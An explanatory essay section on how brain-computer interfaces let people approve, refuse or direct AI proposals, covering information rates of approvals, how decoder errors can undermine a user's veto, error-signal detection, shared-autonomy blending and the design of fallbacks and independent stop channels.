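### How much an approval can express

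Information theory measures a message in bits. An approval answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most 1 bit. A choice among eight options carries at most 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 carry about 100 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is almost 10. Ten words of English carry less, because English is more predictable. Zheng and Meister use an estimate of about 1 bit per character, which gives about 50 bits for ten five-letter words.

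Approvals are usually predictable too. If a user approves 97 percent of proposals, as Claude Code users do, each answer carries only about 0.2 bits of information on average.

The table compares published speeds, using Zheng and Meister's estimate for English. The figure for typing with an implant comes from the website Live in the Future and is less certain than the others.

| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
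|---|---|---|
| Implant that reads intended handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that reads intended typing (2026) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Implant that reads intended speech | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The speech implant's figure overstates its performance, because the same website reports that it got nearly one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Even so, typists are only two to seven times as fast as implants. A paralysed person would gain a lot from closing that gap, since slow typing is one reason to accept a chatbot's suggestion.

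Whether an implant could make a healthy person type faster depends on what limits typing speed. Zheng and Meister argue that the fingers are not the limit. Their evidence includes competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second without having to move quickly. Across many tasks, they estimate that people operate at about 10 bits a second.

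This is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and up to 45 for reading. Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics accepts a ceiling of about 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These differences hardly affect the comparison with AI, because Zheng and Meister expect machines to operate at thousands of bits a second.

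Paradromics also advertises more than 200 bits a second in tests before human trials. That figure measures how much neural data the device transmits, not how fast a person makes choices. Jiang separates what an interface can record, what a decoder can make out, and what the user has selected and confirmed. More electrodes increase what can be recorded and may improve decoding, but selection depends on how quickly the person can decide. Jiang does not rule out Musk's view, because all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and researchers do not yet know whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can express them.

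The number of bits matters less for control than the bandwidth argument implies. One refusal can stop a large project, and a few bits can direct a great deal of activity if they set the goal. In Jiang's example, a person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, while practised movements and the sense of touch handle the rest. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that a paralysed user could ask a robot for a sip of beer in a couple of words.

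The choice of questions matters as well. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million things, because the guesser picks questions that each rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. A user who can only say yes or no could express almost anything to an AI that asked such questions. But if the AI only asks "Shall I go ahead with this plan?", twenty refusals rule out twenty plans and reveal little about what the user wants.

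### When software reads the refusal

All these calculations assume that the AI receives the answer the user gave. If the decoder misreads 5 percent of answers, 5 of every 100 proposals the user refuses will go ahead.

Repeated proposals make this worse. If an AI can make the same proposal again after each refusal, and the decoder's errors are independent, then after fourteen refusals there is a better than even chance that the decoder has misread at least one as approval. A refusal therefore has to prevent the AI from repeating the proposal, at least for a while.

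The decoder can also remove a veto while appearing more accurate. Suppose a user refuses 300 of 10,000 proposals. With a 5 percent error rate, the decoder detects 285 of the refusals but also reads 485 of the 9,700 approvals as refusals, so only 37 percent of the apparent refusals are real. A decoder designed to choose the more likely answer would treat every apparent refusal as an approval. It would be right 97 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, but the user could never refuse anything.

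No known device has an AI propose and the brain approve, but language decoders already use predictions to correct errors, which helps when someone is writing. For a veto, the designer has to treat a missed refusal as much worse than a missed approval.

Asking for two approvals would help, because a refused proposal would go ahead only if the decoder misread both answers. That would happen once in 400 times if the errors were independent, but pain or fatigue may disturb the signal and make both readings wrong. The decoder would also block almost 10 percent of the proposals the user wanted, and the user would have to answer everything twice.

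Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) proposed that every semi-autonomous device linked to a brain should include some form of veto. They added that whether the device is safe, ethical and legal to use will depend on how reliable the veto signal is and whether it can prevent harm in the circumstances. One existing system lets the user override it with deliberate eye movements.

A veto also affects who is to blame. Clausen and colleagues think a person could be liable for failing to use it, like a driver who fails to brake. If the decoder is unreliable, a user could then be held responsible for an action they had tried to stop. Clausen and colleagues suggest that a device could record its own operation to distinguish malfunction from misuse, but they note that this continuous surveillance invades privacy and arguably discriminates against BCI users, since nobody collects such records from other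 people.

When the user can refuse also matters. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* compares a BCI that produces continuous speech with predictive text on a phone. A person texting can reject a suggested word before sending the message, because sending requires a separate command. Continuous speech has no separate sending step, so the paper considers a "no-go" command that would stop the speech partway, though listeners would already have heard the beginning.

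### Error signals as an automatic veto

The brain responds differently when a person notices a mistake, and an EEG can sometimes detect this. Blankertz and colleagues mention studies that detected these error signals in drivers and might help make driving safer. A system could use the signals to stop an AI's action without waiting for the user to answer, which would save effort and spare some users a difficult command.

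An error signal shows that something looked wrong to the user, but that is not quite a refusal. A user might be surprised by a suggestion and then decide that it is better than their own idea. Jiang argues more generally that a decoded brain state becomes a person's communication only when the person selects and authorises it. For example, someone may prepare an action and then cancel it. An error signal also occurs only if the user notices the mistake, so it would do little for a person who has stopped paying attention.

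False alarms would be common. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposals are bad, and the detector responds to 80 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. It would stop four bad proposals and between nine and ten good ones, so about 70 percent of the stops would be mistakes. This would be tolerable if the system paused at each stop and asked the user what to do. Using a similar signal to approve proposals would be much riskier, because an error would cause an action instead of a delay.

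### Designs that would let the person propose

A user would have something close to a proposer's role if they stated the goal and the AI had to work within it. In the running example, the user would then get exactly 0.3 and score 1 on the sensitivity test. If the goal didn't bind the AI, it would still offer 0.6.

Stating a goal can take less effort than approving every step. A user with the handwriting implant would need about 100 seconds to write a thirty-word instruction, but eight minutes to give sixty approvals at eight seconds each. Thirty words would leave many details for the AI to fill in, though, and the user would still need to check the results and revise the goal.

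Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe a similar division of work, in which the person leads by setting goals, making the important decisions and overriding the machine when necessary. In many of the systems they review, a formula blends the two sides' commands:

final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × AI's command

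When α is 0 the user has full control, and when it is 1 the AI does. Some systems raise α as the AI becomes more confident that it knows the user's goal. An AI that is confident but wrong would then have the most influence just when the user most needs to correct it. A limit on α that only the user could raise would prevent this, but the user would have to do more of the steering.

A wide menu also brings the user closer to proposing, but it takes time to read. The table estimates the time needed to produce one ten-word reply, using the 28 to 45 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for reading. It leaves out the time to decide and select an answer.

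| How the user produces the reply | Time | Most the user can express |
|---|---|---|
| Approves one draft | 1 to 2 seconds | 1 bit |
| Picks from eight drafts | 9 to 14 seconds | 3 bits |
| Writes it with the speech implant | 10 seconds | About 50 bits |
| Writes it with the handwriting implant | 33 seconds | About 50 bits |

Doubling the length of a menu doubles the reading but adds only one bit to the user's choice. A menu of eight options saves about twenty seconds with the handwriting implant and almost nothing with the speech implant, apart from the time spent correcting errors. Faster decoders may give users more control by letting them write their own replies than by letting them approve drafts more quickly. This is the strongest argument for the bandwidth Musk wants, though it applies to people who cannot speak or type.

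A refusal, or no answer, should lead to a fallback that the user finds acceptable. In most cases that means the AI does nothing and can undo its last step. But doing nothing is not always safe. If a robotic arm is holding a cup at the user's mouth, it should probably lower the cup. The user, not the AI, should choose these fallbacks in advance. The drawback is that useful actions will sometimes be delayed because the user was too tired to answer.

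The stop signal should come from a different source than the approvals, so that one fault can't disable both. Clausen and colleagues noted that many people who have tested brain-computer interfaces could also have controlled the device with their muscles or eyes. If the decoder and an eye-movement switch each missed 5 percent of refusals independently, a refusal sent through both would fail 1 time in 400. With the eye-movement switch, the user would have to keep watching, and some ordinary eye movements would stop the device by accident.

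A few people have no way to communicate except through a brain-computer interface (BCI). In 2017, Clausen and colleagues knew of reliable reports of only four people with complete locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even their eyes, answering yes-or-no questions through a BCI. To calibrate such a system, researchers may ask about facts that the family has confirmed, such as a daughter's name. Asking similar questions at random times, with "no" as the true answer, could show how many refusals the decoder misses. Each question would use some of the user's limited energy and require the family to share more personal details.
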